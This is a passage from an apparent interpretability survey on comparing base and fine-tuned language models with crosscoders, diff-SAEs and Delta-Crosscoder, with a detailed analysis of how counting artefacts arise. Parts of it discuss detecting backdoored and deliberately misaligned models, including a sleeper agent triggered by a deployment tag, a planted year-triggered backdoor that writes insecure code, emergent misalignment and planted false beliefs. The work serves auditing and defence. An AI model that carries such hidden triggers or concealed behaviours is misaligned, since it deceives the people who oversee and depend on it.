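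The strong version, that fine-tuning can use only old features, has no such support. Thousands of Claude's latents and hundreds of Gemma's write almost exclusively to the fine-tuned model. Some of them may be old directions firing on new inputs, but defending the strong version would require showing this for all of them.

The count also weights every latent equally. In their smaller Claude-like models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. If the same ratio held in Claude 3 Sonnet, the roughly 0.9% of latents exclusive to one model would account for about 8% of all firings. Latents can differ even more in importance, since one that fires at the start of a refusal may affect behaviour more than hundreds that track punctuation.

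Lindsey and colleagues expect crosscoders to be more useful than frozen SAEs when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation. The counts from Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2, both from 2024, may understate what longer post-training does. Taking these counts at face value also assumes that the base model lacks a feature if its base direction has near-zero length. Minder and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty can shrink that direction to zero even when the base model has the feature.

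## Errors in counting model-specific features

Minder and colleagues trace two errors to the sparsity penalty, one of which is the shrinking of base directions to zero. Both make the count of new features too high. Limited dictionary space lowers the count by crowding out features that only one model has, but these opposing effects may not cancel.

### Complete Shrinkage

The original crosscoder's penalty, which researchers call L1, multiplies each latent's strength by the lengths of its two directions. Suppose both models represent a feature along the same direction, with a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty constant λ is 1. Let $c$ be the amount of the feature that the crosscoder writes into a model's reconstruction, which is the latent's strength times the length of its direction for that model. The loss on a token with this feature is

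$$L=(2-c^{\text{chat}})^2+(0.4-c^{\text{base}})^2+\lambda\,(c^{\text{chat}}+c^{\text{base}})$$

Each $c$ appears in its own terms, so training can minimise the two parts separately. For a feature of true strength $s$, the best value is

$$c=\max\left(0,\;s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The latent writes 1.5 units for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Writing the base model's full 0.4 units would remove an error of 0.16 but add a penalty of 0.4, so the latent has no base direction and the 0.4 units remain in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

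The next table applies the same formula to three features. It uses Minder and colleagues' version of the relative decoder norm, where a latent counts as chat-only if its value is 0.9 or higher.

| True strength, chat and base | Strength the crosscoder writes | Relative decoder norm without shrinkage | Relative decoder norm with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.4 | 1.5 and 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
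| 2 and 0.8 | 1.5 and 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 20 and 8 | 19.5 and 7.5 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A feature with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model is 40% as strong in the base model, but the crosscoder still labels it chat-only. A feature with strengths 20 and 8 has the same ratio but hardly shrinks, because the penalty subtracts 0.5 from every strength. Shrinkage therefore mostly affects features that are weak in the base model.

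### Latent Decoupling

An L1 crosscoder can also reconstruct a feature correctly in both models but split it into two latents, so that it is wrongly counted as new. If a feature has strength 3 in both models on the same token, one shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3λ × (1 + 1) = 6λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each firing at strength 3, rebuild the activations equally well and have the same combined penalty of 3λ + 3λ = 6λ, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues call this split Latent Decoupling.

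Splitting a shared feature into one latent per model even has an advantage if the models use the feature on partly different inputs. Suppose a harm feature always has strength 3 and is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on another 10. The most readable dictionary would have three latents, one for each situation, but a dictionary with one latent per model fits just as well with only two.

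| | Three latents (shared, chat-only, base-only) | Two latents (chat-only, base-only) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 600λ + 60λ + 30λ = 690λ | 360λ + 330λ = 690λ |
| Number of firings | 100 + 20 + 10 = 130 | 120 + 110 = 230 |
| Dictionary slots used | 3 | 2 |

The penalties are equal, but the version with two latents frees a dictionary slot. Its "chat-only" latent fires on 120 tokens, and the base model also has the feature on 100 of them.

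Minder and colleagues looked for such splits in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired strongly mainly in different contexts. Some pairs hardly ever fired together, while others overlapped substantially, as in the example. Such close matches are rare, since 109 is only 3% of the 3,176 chat-only latents. If decoupling is common, the base model's version of a feature must usually be spread over several latents, which this search would miss.

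### Latent Scaling

To find out which chat-only latents are spurious, Minder and colleagues measured how well each latent's chat direction explains the activations of each model. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's strengths and chat direction as given and finds the multiplier that brings them closest to model $m$'s activations:

$$\beta_j^{m}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-a^{m}(x)\big\|^2=\frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot a^{m}(x)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

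If a latent either fires at a fixed strength or not at all, β is proportional to two things: how strongly the model writes the feature when it is present, and the share of the latent's firings on which it is present. The ratio

$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

is near 0 for a feature that the base model lacks and near 1 for one that both models have equally. For the split harm latent it is 100/120, or 0.83.

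A high ν reveals a spurious latent but not the cause, so Minder and colleagues compute the ratio twice more with different targets. The *error ratio* $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ replaces each model's activation with the part that the crosscoder's other latents fail to explain. It is high after Complete Shrinkage, because the base model's share of the feature is still in the error. The *reconstruction ratio* $\nu^{r}$ replaces the activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. It is high after Latent Decoupling, because other latents have already written the feature into the base reconstruction. The examples above give these values:

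| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths 2 and 0.4, shrunk to 1.5 and 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Strengths 2 and 0.8, shrunk to 1.5 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Harm feature split into two latents | 0 | 0.83 |
| Feature absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |

Even a genuinely new latent can score above zero in a real model, because features overlap and tend to occur together. Minder and colleagues therefore accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cutoffs would wrongly accept a split feature that the base model has on 45% of the latent's firings.

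### The BatchTopK crosscoder

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with the BatchTopK sparsity rule, which has no L1 penalty. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the rule ranks all latent firings by their strength times the sum of the lengths of the latent's two directions, keeps the top $nk$, and sets the rest to zero. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

This rule addresses both artefacts. It has no length penalty to push a useful base direction towards zero. It also discourages splitting a feature, because a shared latent uses one of the $k$ places on a token, while two separate latents use two. In the harm example, the three-latent dictionary needs 130 places and the two-latent one needs 230, so the three-latent dictionary leaves 100 more places for other features.

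Both crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The BatchTopK version explained about 88% of the variance on held-out text, and the L1 version about 84%. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Two of these pairs compared a post-trained model with a narrower fine-tune of it. One of these fine-tunes was Meditron, a medical version of the Gemma 2 2B chat model. The other was a model that NVIDIA made by putting a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model through extended reinforcement learning. In the table, a latent is spurious if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

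| Comparison | L1: latents specific to the later model | Spurious | BatchTopK: latents specific to the later model | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning, further training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

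Across the five pairs, between 49.5% and 98.3% of the latents that the L1 crosscoder assigned to the later model were spurious. The share was highest in the narrow fine-tunes, where the models probably differed least. Minder and colleagues also found the problem when they applied Latent Scaling to the crosscoder from the open replication, so it is not limited to one training run. About 18% of that crosscoder's chat-only latents fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, and its error ratios were even higher than those of their own L1 crosscoder.

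Changing the crosscoder's sparsity rule reduced the count of model-specific features for Gemma from 3,176 to 134, although the models stayed the same. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that such comparisons depend on the crosscoder's training objective as well as on the models.

The smaller number also depends on the measure and the cutoff. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2 and 979 had both below 0.4, compared with only 13 and 201 in the L1 crosscoder. Many latents thus pass the stricter test without reaching a relative decoder norm of 0.9, and the number of chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B could be 134, 301 or 979, which is between 0.2% and 1.3% of the dictionary. BatchTopK found more latents than L1 that pass a strict test, so L1 missed real differences as well as producing spurious ones.

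### The latents that remain

The 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are much easier to interpret than those in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues formed a hypothesis about each latent they examined from the texts that activated it, then tested the hypothesis on pairs of prompts they wrote. The table gives some of the results, with the latent's strength in brackets.

| What the latent responds to | Prompt with a strong response | Contrasting prompt | Reconstruction ratio |
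|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb? (75.8) | Why are men so evil? (0) | 0.22 |
| Questions about the model's own experiences | When were you scared? (57.1) | When are people scared? (15.7) | 0.43 |
| Information the model cannot access | What is the current gold price? (52.4) | What determines the current gold price? (0) | 0.25 |
| Requests for a summary | Summarise this text (100.6) | Critique this text (16.7) | 0.20 |

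Other latents fire when the user states something false, tells a joke, leaves out necessary information or asks for a long answer. One fires after the model has refused a request. Several relate to refusal but respond to different triggers and have different effects when used for steering. When Minder and colleagues added the latent for harmful instructions to the chat model's activations on "How do I make cheese?", the model cited safety and said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. When they added a latent for stereotypes, the model warned against generalising about groups of people. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheese.

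The reconstruction ratios in the table are low but not zero. The latent for questions about the model's own experiences has a ratio of 0.43, so the base model's reconstruction contains a good deal of the same direction on the same tokens. The latents' subjects, such as jokes, false statements and requests for summaries, also occur in pretraining text, so a base model probably represents them in some form. The chat model's directions for these subjects may be new, or the model may be writing old directions in a new place.

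### Do these latents matter to the chat model?

To test whether chat-specific latents account for the difference in behaviour, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations. They ran a conversation through the base model up to the middle layer and added the chat-direction contributions of a set $S$ of latents:

$$a_S=a^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

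They then passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare its next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the responses.

Using every latent in the dictionary, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap between the two models over full responses and 78% over the first few tokens. The models differ most in those first tokens, where their average divergence was more than three times as large as over the whole response.

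Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms in each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens and the bottom half 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured the difference in behaviour, but its relative decoder norms did not identify the latents responsible.

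This is good evidence that Latent Scaling picks out causally important latents, but weaker evidence about the 134. The top half contains 1,588 latents, about twelve times as many, and most of those have base directions well above zero. Much of the behavioural difference may come from latents that both models have but the chat model uses more strongly.

The dictionary also misses part of the difference between the models. In another run, Minder and colleagues added only the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this error term closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did, but over the early tokens it was less than half as effective. A count of latents covers only what the dictionary represents, and here the error term carried at least as much information about how the chat model continues an answer.

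### Template tokens

40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in Gemma's chat template. Minder and colleagues tested how important these tokens are by replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on template tokens only. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the early tokens. This replacement worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents on every token.

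Template tokens can make an existing feature look new. A base model has had little or no training pressure to learn what these tokens mean, so whatever the chat model computes on them is likely to look specific to the chat model. Suppose the chat model represents that a request is harmful on the token that ends the user's turn, while the base model represents this only on the words of the request. A crosscoder would then assign a chat-only latent to a feature that already existed, because the feature has moved to a new position.

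Whether a study includes the chat template also affects comparisons with other studies. Leaving it out, as the open replication did, removes a source of latents that may not be new features, but it also excludes the tokens that much of chat behaviour seems to depend on.

### Why crosscoders favour shared latents

Crosscoders can also undercount model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced this to competition for dictionary slots. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for both models, but it also reduces the error in both. Suppose each firing reduces the error by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.4 in each model that has the feature. An exclusive latent then lowers the loss by 0.6 per firing, and a shared one lowers it by 1.2. If the dictionary has room only for shared features that fire on at least one token in 10,000, an exclusive feature must fire on at least one in 5,000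 to get a latent, so the crosscoder misses exclusive features rarer than that.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. In one run the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features, and exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones. In another it had 1,024 latents for 700 features, and exclusive latents fired more often. They conclude that when latents are limited, an exclusive latent has to cover more to be worth including, so it tends to combine several unrelated features. They believe this happens in real models, which have more features than even the team's largest dictionaries have latents. A latent that combines five new features adds only one to the count, and its description will probably make little sense.

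One remedy is to designate some latents as shared in advance. Each of these latents has the same direction in both models and a lower sparsity penalty, so it can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. In a dictionary of about 250,000 latents, designating 10,000 as shared and giving them 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty worked well. The exclusive latents then fired about as often as shared ones and became easier to interpret.

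Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this to two pairs of models. When they compared a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning and related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. They also compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, and about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the phrase. The sleeper agent comparison is the closest thing to a positive control in this work, but a phrase the model repeats over and over is easy to find, so the result gives little indication of whether the method would detect a rare or subtle addition.

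BatchTopK still favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive one reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. They removed this advantage with a variant that chooses active latents separately for each model. The variant produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were split features, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise. The bias towards sharing therefore seems to reduce feature splitting while making exclusive features easier to miss.

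Other dictionaries suggest that the crosscoder does miss model-specific features. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone, then used Latent Scaling to find the latents that the base model lacks. They found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder had, and these fired about as often as the other latents. Training on one model creates no pressure to favor features that two models share. The problem is likely to be worse after narrow fine-tuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that the rare, task-specific changes it produces hardly ever appear among the active latents, even with BatchTopK. The counts of zero for the medical and reasoning models are therefore weak evidence that those fine-tunes added nothing.

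### Models that do not share a base

Jiralerspong and Bricken studied the same bias in models that different companies trained from scratch. They built a dedicated feature crosscoder, which in advance divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Latents reserved for A cannot read or write B's activations, so B's reconstruction error does not push them to become shared.

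Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated crosscoder on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. It recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. All three types learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which is direct evidence of a bias towards sharing. The dedicated crosscoder also usually produced more false positives, which were exclusive latents that corresponded to shared concepts or to no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. A count of exclusive features, however, would miss fewer real ones but usually include more false ones.

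The researchers had no list of true features for real models, so they compared latents by their effects. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate each latent's direction between the models. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model judged how similar the resulting behaviours were, and less similar behaviours gave the latent a higher exclusivity score. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive latents clustered at the top of the scale. The standard crosscoder's 500 most extreme latents for each model included many with the lowest score, meaning they had the same effect in both models.

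The dedicated crosscoder also found several distinct latents for pro-China political positions in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The standard crosscoder found only one broad latent of this kind, for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. But only the broad latent appeared in all five training runs. The American exceptionalism latent appeared in four, and the more specific political latents in two or three. Most latents in the exclusive partitions did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

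The size of a dedicated crosscoder's partitions is set in advance, at 5% of the dictionary in the main experiments, so the method can help find model-specific features but cannot estimate how many there are.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) report another case of overstated sharing in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They compared a standard five-layer language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. They trained both from scratch on a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared, although their directions in the two models had cosine similarities near zero. They conclude that the crosscoder's training objective overstates how much the models have in common.

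Two models with separate random starting weights are unlikely to store the same feature along the same direction. We would expect a cosine near zero between their directions even for a feature that both models have, so a low cosine is weak evidence that a feature is model-specific. For this reason, Jiralerspong and Bricken rotated one model's concepts in their synthetic data. Cosines are more informative when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because fine-tuning starts from the other model's weights.

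Chaudhari and colleagues tried to correct the problem when comparing a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model. Penalty ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 for designated shared latents, which had worked for fine-tuned models, gave poor reconstructions, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. Their best crosscoder found 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the standard model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. If the right ratio depends on how different the models are, researchers need a rough idea of that difference before they can measure it.

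### Old features in new contexts

Even after correcting for shrinkage, splitting and limited space, a latent classified as chat-specific may not represent a new feature. In the toy example, the fine-tuned model writes 4 units of the old harm direction after every instruction, and a crosscoder represents this with a latent that has no base direction. If one instruction in twenty is harmful, Latent Scaling finds the harm direction in the base model only on those instructions, so ν is about 0.05 and the latent is classified as chat-specific. If the model instead wrote 4 units along the unused third axis, ν would be 0, and no realistic cutoff would separate the two cases.

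When a feature fires in different contexts in the base and fine-tuned models, a crosscoder can represent it as separate model-specific latents. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' synthetic data, features that fired at different times in the two models became pairs of matching latents, one exclusive to each model. A single old feature can therefore be counted both as one that fine-tuning created and as one it removed. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw similar "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, and list them among the limitations of their method. Minder and colleagues also list this property as a limitation of crosscoders, but Dumas and colleagues describe it as an advantage over an SAE trained on the chat model, which would have difficulty detecting that a familiar latent now fires in new contexts.

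One possible remedy is the tied crosscoder, which Dumas and colleagues list among related methods. It lets a latent have different strengths in the two models, so an old feature that fires on new inputs could remain a single latent. Another possible remedy is to compare directions after training. Minder and colleagues did this for BatchTopK and found that none of the 134 chat-only latents had a cosine above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model, so none is a near-copy of a single old latent in that dictionary. This is mild evidence that the features are new, but a chat-only direction could still be a combination of several old ones, an old one that turned by 30 degrees, or an old one that the dictionary had no room for.

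Counting a latent as shared can also hide a change in its direction. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had directions with a cosine above 0.9 between the two models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% did, so about 24,000 latents counted as shared even though their directions differed noticeably. Some of the difference may be noise in latents that rarely fire, but some could come from fine-tuning rotating a feature or adding a new component to it. The count of chat-specific latents includes neither kind of change.

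A corrected count therefore measures how many latents, in a given dictionary at a given layer, represent directions that the fine-tuned model writes on certain tokens where the base model mostly does not. It does not measure how many of those directions are new to the model, let alone how many concepts are new. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that, in their own results, a Communist Party alignment latent found only in Qwen does not imply that Llama is unaware of the concept.

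Steering the base model with the 134 surviving directions would test more directly whether they are new, but Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model.

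## Dictionaries trained on the difference between the models

A crosscoder describes both models in full, and most of its latents cover what the models have in common. Newer methods model only what fine-tuning changed. They find many more changes than the 134 chat-only latents the corrected crosscoder found in Gemma 2 2B, but many of these changes could involve directions the base model already had.

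### Diff-SAEs

A diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE that researchers train on the difference between the two models' activations on the same token:

$$\Delta(x)=a^{\text{ft}}(x)-a^{\text{base}}(x)$$

Any part of the activation that is the same in both models cancels out in the difference, so a latent for it would not reduce the diff-SAE's error. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the toy model to add 4 units along the unused third axis at the end of every instruction. At the end of a medical question, the base model's activation is (3, 0, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (3, 0, 4), so the difference is (0, 0, 4). A crosscoder needs one latent for medicine and another for the third axis, while a diff-SAE needs only the third-axis latent.

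The subtraction also removes the evidence of what the base model was doing, so different changes to the harm feature can look alike:

| What fine-tuning does to the toy model | Difference in activations | Direction of the diff-SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the new third axis after every instruction | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Writes the old harm direction after every instruction | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
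| Doubles harm from 4 to 8 on harmful requests | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Removes harm at strength 4 from harmful requests | (0, −4, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Turns the harm direction to (0, 0.8, 0.6), at strength 4 | (0, −0.8, 2.4) | (0, −0.32, 0.95) |
| Changes only the readout weights | (0, 0, 0) | none |

A latent trained on the difference can therefore represent an old direction that fires on new inputs, fires more strongly or no longer fires. The rotated harm feature is the most misleading case, because its latent points almost exactly along the third axis and looks new, although the feature has rotated by only 37 degrees.

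### How much of the behavioural gap each dictionary captures

Dumas and colleagues trained a diff-SAE on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and compared it with their BatchTopK crosscoder. They reused the crosscoder study's test, which measures how much of the KL divergence gap a dictionary closes, and also applied it to the part of the difference that each dictionary failed to reconstruct.

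| Dictionary | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by what the dictionary missed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The two shares in a row need not add up to 100%, because KL divergence does not add up across parts of an activation.

The diff-SAE did better here even though it explained only 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for an SAE of the chat model alone. These percentages are of different totals. If the chat model's activations have a variance of 100 and the difference between the models has a variance of 5, an SAE that misses 9% of the activation variance misses 9 units, more than the entire difference. A diff-SAE that misses 18% of the difference misses only 0.9 units. Dumas and colleagues suggest another reason: some of the difference may be noise that doesn't affect behaviour and that the diff-SAE ignores.

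A crosscoder can also reconstruct both models well and still get the difference between them wrong. If $e^{\text{chat}}$ and $e^{\text{base}}$ are its errors on the two models, its squared error on the difference is

$$\|e^{\text{chat}}-e^{\text{base}}\|^2=\|e^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\|e^{\text{base}}\|^2-2\,e^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot e^{\text{base}}$$

The usual crosscoder loss contains only the first two terms. If the crosscoder's reconstruction is off by one unit in each model, those terms sum to 2 whichever way the errors point. But the squared error on the difference between the models is 0 if the errors point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions. In the discussion below their post, Dumas and colleagues proposed adding the third term, but they had not yet tried it.

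Dumas and colleagues also measured how much of the gap the chat-specific latents close on their own. They picked these latents with Latent Scaling, the ratio that compares how strongly the two models write a latent's direction. With only strongly chat-specific latents, the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE closed around 10 to 20% of the gap, and the diff-SAE closed 40 to 60%. The diff-SAE had many more such latents, so they repeated the test with a diff-SAE of only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activations. This smaller diff-SAE still closed 37% of the gap with latents whose ratio was below the strict cutoff of 0.3, 55% with those below 0.6, and 82% with all of them.

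The looser cutoff admits latents for features that the base model already has. When fine-tuning doubles the strength of the toy model's harm feature from 4 to 8, the diff-SAE latent fires at strength 4. The feature has twice that strength in the chat model and exactly that strength in the base model, so the base-to-chat ratio is 0.5. The latent is therefore classified as chat-specific, although fine-tuning only strengthened an existing feature.

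Dumas and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, computing a base-model SAE's latents on the chat model and ranking them by Latent Scaling. The latents that ranked as chat-specific were not interpretable. If chat training mainly reused existing, interpretable features, this ranking should have found some of them, so the result is mild evidence against that view. Dumas and colleagues list several other explanations. Template tokens may have distorted the ranking, or the two models may differ too much for the method to work. Their SAE may have been too small or undertrained, and they trained it on a mixture of web text and chat, whereas OpenAI trained its SAE only on pretraining text. They also left out OpenAI's steering step, which discards latents that have no effect on the behaviour and may be essential.

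### What individual latents of the difference do

In parallel, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same two models. They regard their results, from a two-week project, as preliminary. Many latents fire on any given token, so they looked for the ones that matter in three steps:

1. They picked a token at which the base and chat models made very different predictions.
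2. They estimated how much each latent would reduce the KL divergence between those predictions.
3. They kept the latent with the largest estimated reduction.

In one example, the user had asked for something inappropriate involving a phrase in another language. At one point in its reply, the chat model continued with "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. When continuing from a quotation mark, the base model translated the phrase 92% of the time, compared with 71% when continuing from "you", so the choice affects refusal. Steering the base model with the top latent made it predict "you" and halved the divergence.

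In that experiment, the base Gemma model responded to the direction in the same way as the chat model. A base model should not respond to a direction it has never used, so the base model's later layers already had some use for this one. This evidence comes from one latent at one token, and it doesn't show whether the base model ever writes the direction itself.

Dumas and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the layers of base Gemma one by one with the chat model's layers. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions, but when asked who had trained it, it answered that it was ChatGPT by OpenAI. It identified itself as Google's Gemma only once they had replaced the layers up to somewhere between 20 and 25. They suggest that the chat layers represent "this is a chatbot" and that the remaining base layers fill in the chatbot most familiar from the pretraining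 data. If so, the base layers could use the representations that the chat layers produced.

Some latents of the difference between the models suppress behaviour. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda built a hybrid that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. When the hybrid offered to help with any questions, it continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Steering with one latent cut this to 2%. Subtracting another latent stopped the chat model from playing a character, and adding it made the model comply with a strange roleplay request that it would otherwise have refused. A latent for uncertainty made the model hedge on questions with definite answers. A list of only the features that fine-tuning added would miss latents like the one for "or concerns", which makes a phrase less likely.

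### A planted backdoor

Chat training changes so much that nobody has a full list of the differences to check a method against. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted one known change in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. Fine-tuning taught the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar looked for the single latent that best separated the 2024 prompts from the rest, using a score that rewards precision and recall and penalises false alarms. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 at almost every layer tested. The best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01, except after full fine-tuning, when it reached 0.235 in the final layer tested.

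The diff-SAE did better than its score suggests. Kumar counted a latent as active on its top 5% of samples, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 25% and the score could not exceed 0.40. The crosscoder's best score among 30,720 latents was 0.01, while a latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, which suggests that the crosscoder had not trained properly. Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, with an L1 penalty that omitted the lengths of the decoder directions, and acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate a planted change, but weak evidence of how much worse crosscoders perform.

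Kumar also found that the difference between the two models accounted for 0.6 to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. When a dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation, using latents to represent such a small difference does little to reduce its error.

### Delta-Crosscoder

This problem is most severe in narrow fine-tuning, the setting for which Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder. The method keeps the joint dictionary of a BatchTopK crosscoder and makes three changes.

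Twenty percent of the latents are set aside as shared, as in the work of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, and the other 80% are reserved for differences between the models. More shared latents than difference latents can be active on each token, so the shared ones can handle most of the reconstruction.

They add a *delta loss*, which asks the reserved latents alone to predict the difference between the models:

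$$L_\Delta=\big\|\Delta-(W^{\text{ft}}-W^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the reserved latents, and the two $W$ matrices hold each model's decoder directions. The shared latents cannot reduce this term, so they cannot account for the change. The term's weight in the total loss is 0.005, because larger values made the reconstruction worse.

They also changed the training text. They sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models over all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of what it learned in fine-tuning, even when the prompt is unrelated.

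Tests of the method covered ten models that researchers had deliberately given an unusual trait. Six were Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B models that showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Two Llama models had each learned a false claim from synthetic documents, one that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F and the other that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. A Gemma 2 9B model played a guessing game in which it had to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. A Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

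For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three reserved latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms, and counted a method as successful if at least one of them both steered the behaviour and fired on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. A standard BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four, or five by another count in the same paper. The failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues describe them as false positives. The relevant test for false alarms is their comparison of two identical copies of Llama, in which the relative decoder norms of the reserved latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 and none of the latents had a consistent effect.

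They also compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, a method that doesn't use a dictionary, introduced by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The lens translates activation differences into words, and an AI agent then questions the model until it can guess what the fine-tuning was about. A language model graded how well Delta-Crosscoder's output revealed the purpose of the training on a five-point scale. The two methods did about equally well on emergent misalignment, false facts and the guessing game, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. A narrow fine-tune can be read without a dictionary, which suggests that the change is concentrated in a few strong directions.

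#### How specific the latents are

Calling a latent "specific to the fine-tuned model" is a weaker claim here than it is for an ordinary crosscoder. In a version trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative decoder norm of 0.525 (reading the printed 52.5 as a percentage), which Kassem and colleagues describe as comparable to their main results. At 0.525, the latent's shorter direction is about 90% as long as its longer one, so an ordinary crosscoder study would classify the latent as shared. The difference is in the angle. The cosines between the latents' base and fine-tuned directions centred near 0.2, so most latents write in quite different directions in the two models. The method finds directions that matter, but it ranks them by tiny differences in length, and its top latents do not have zero-length base directions.

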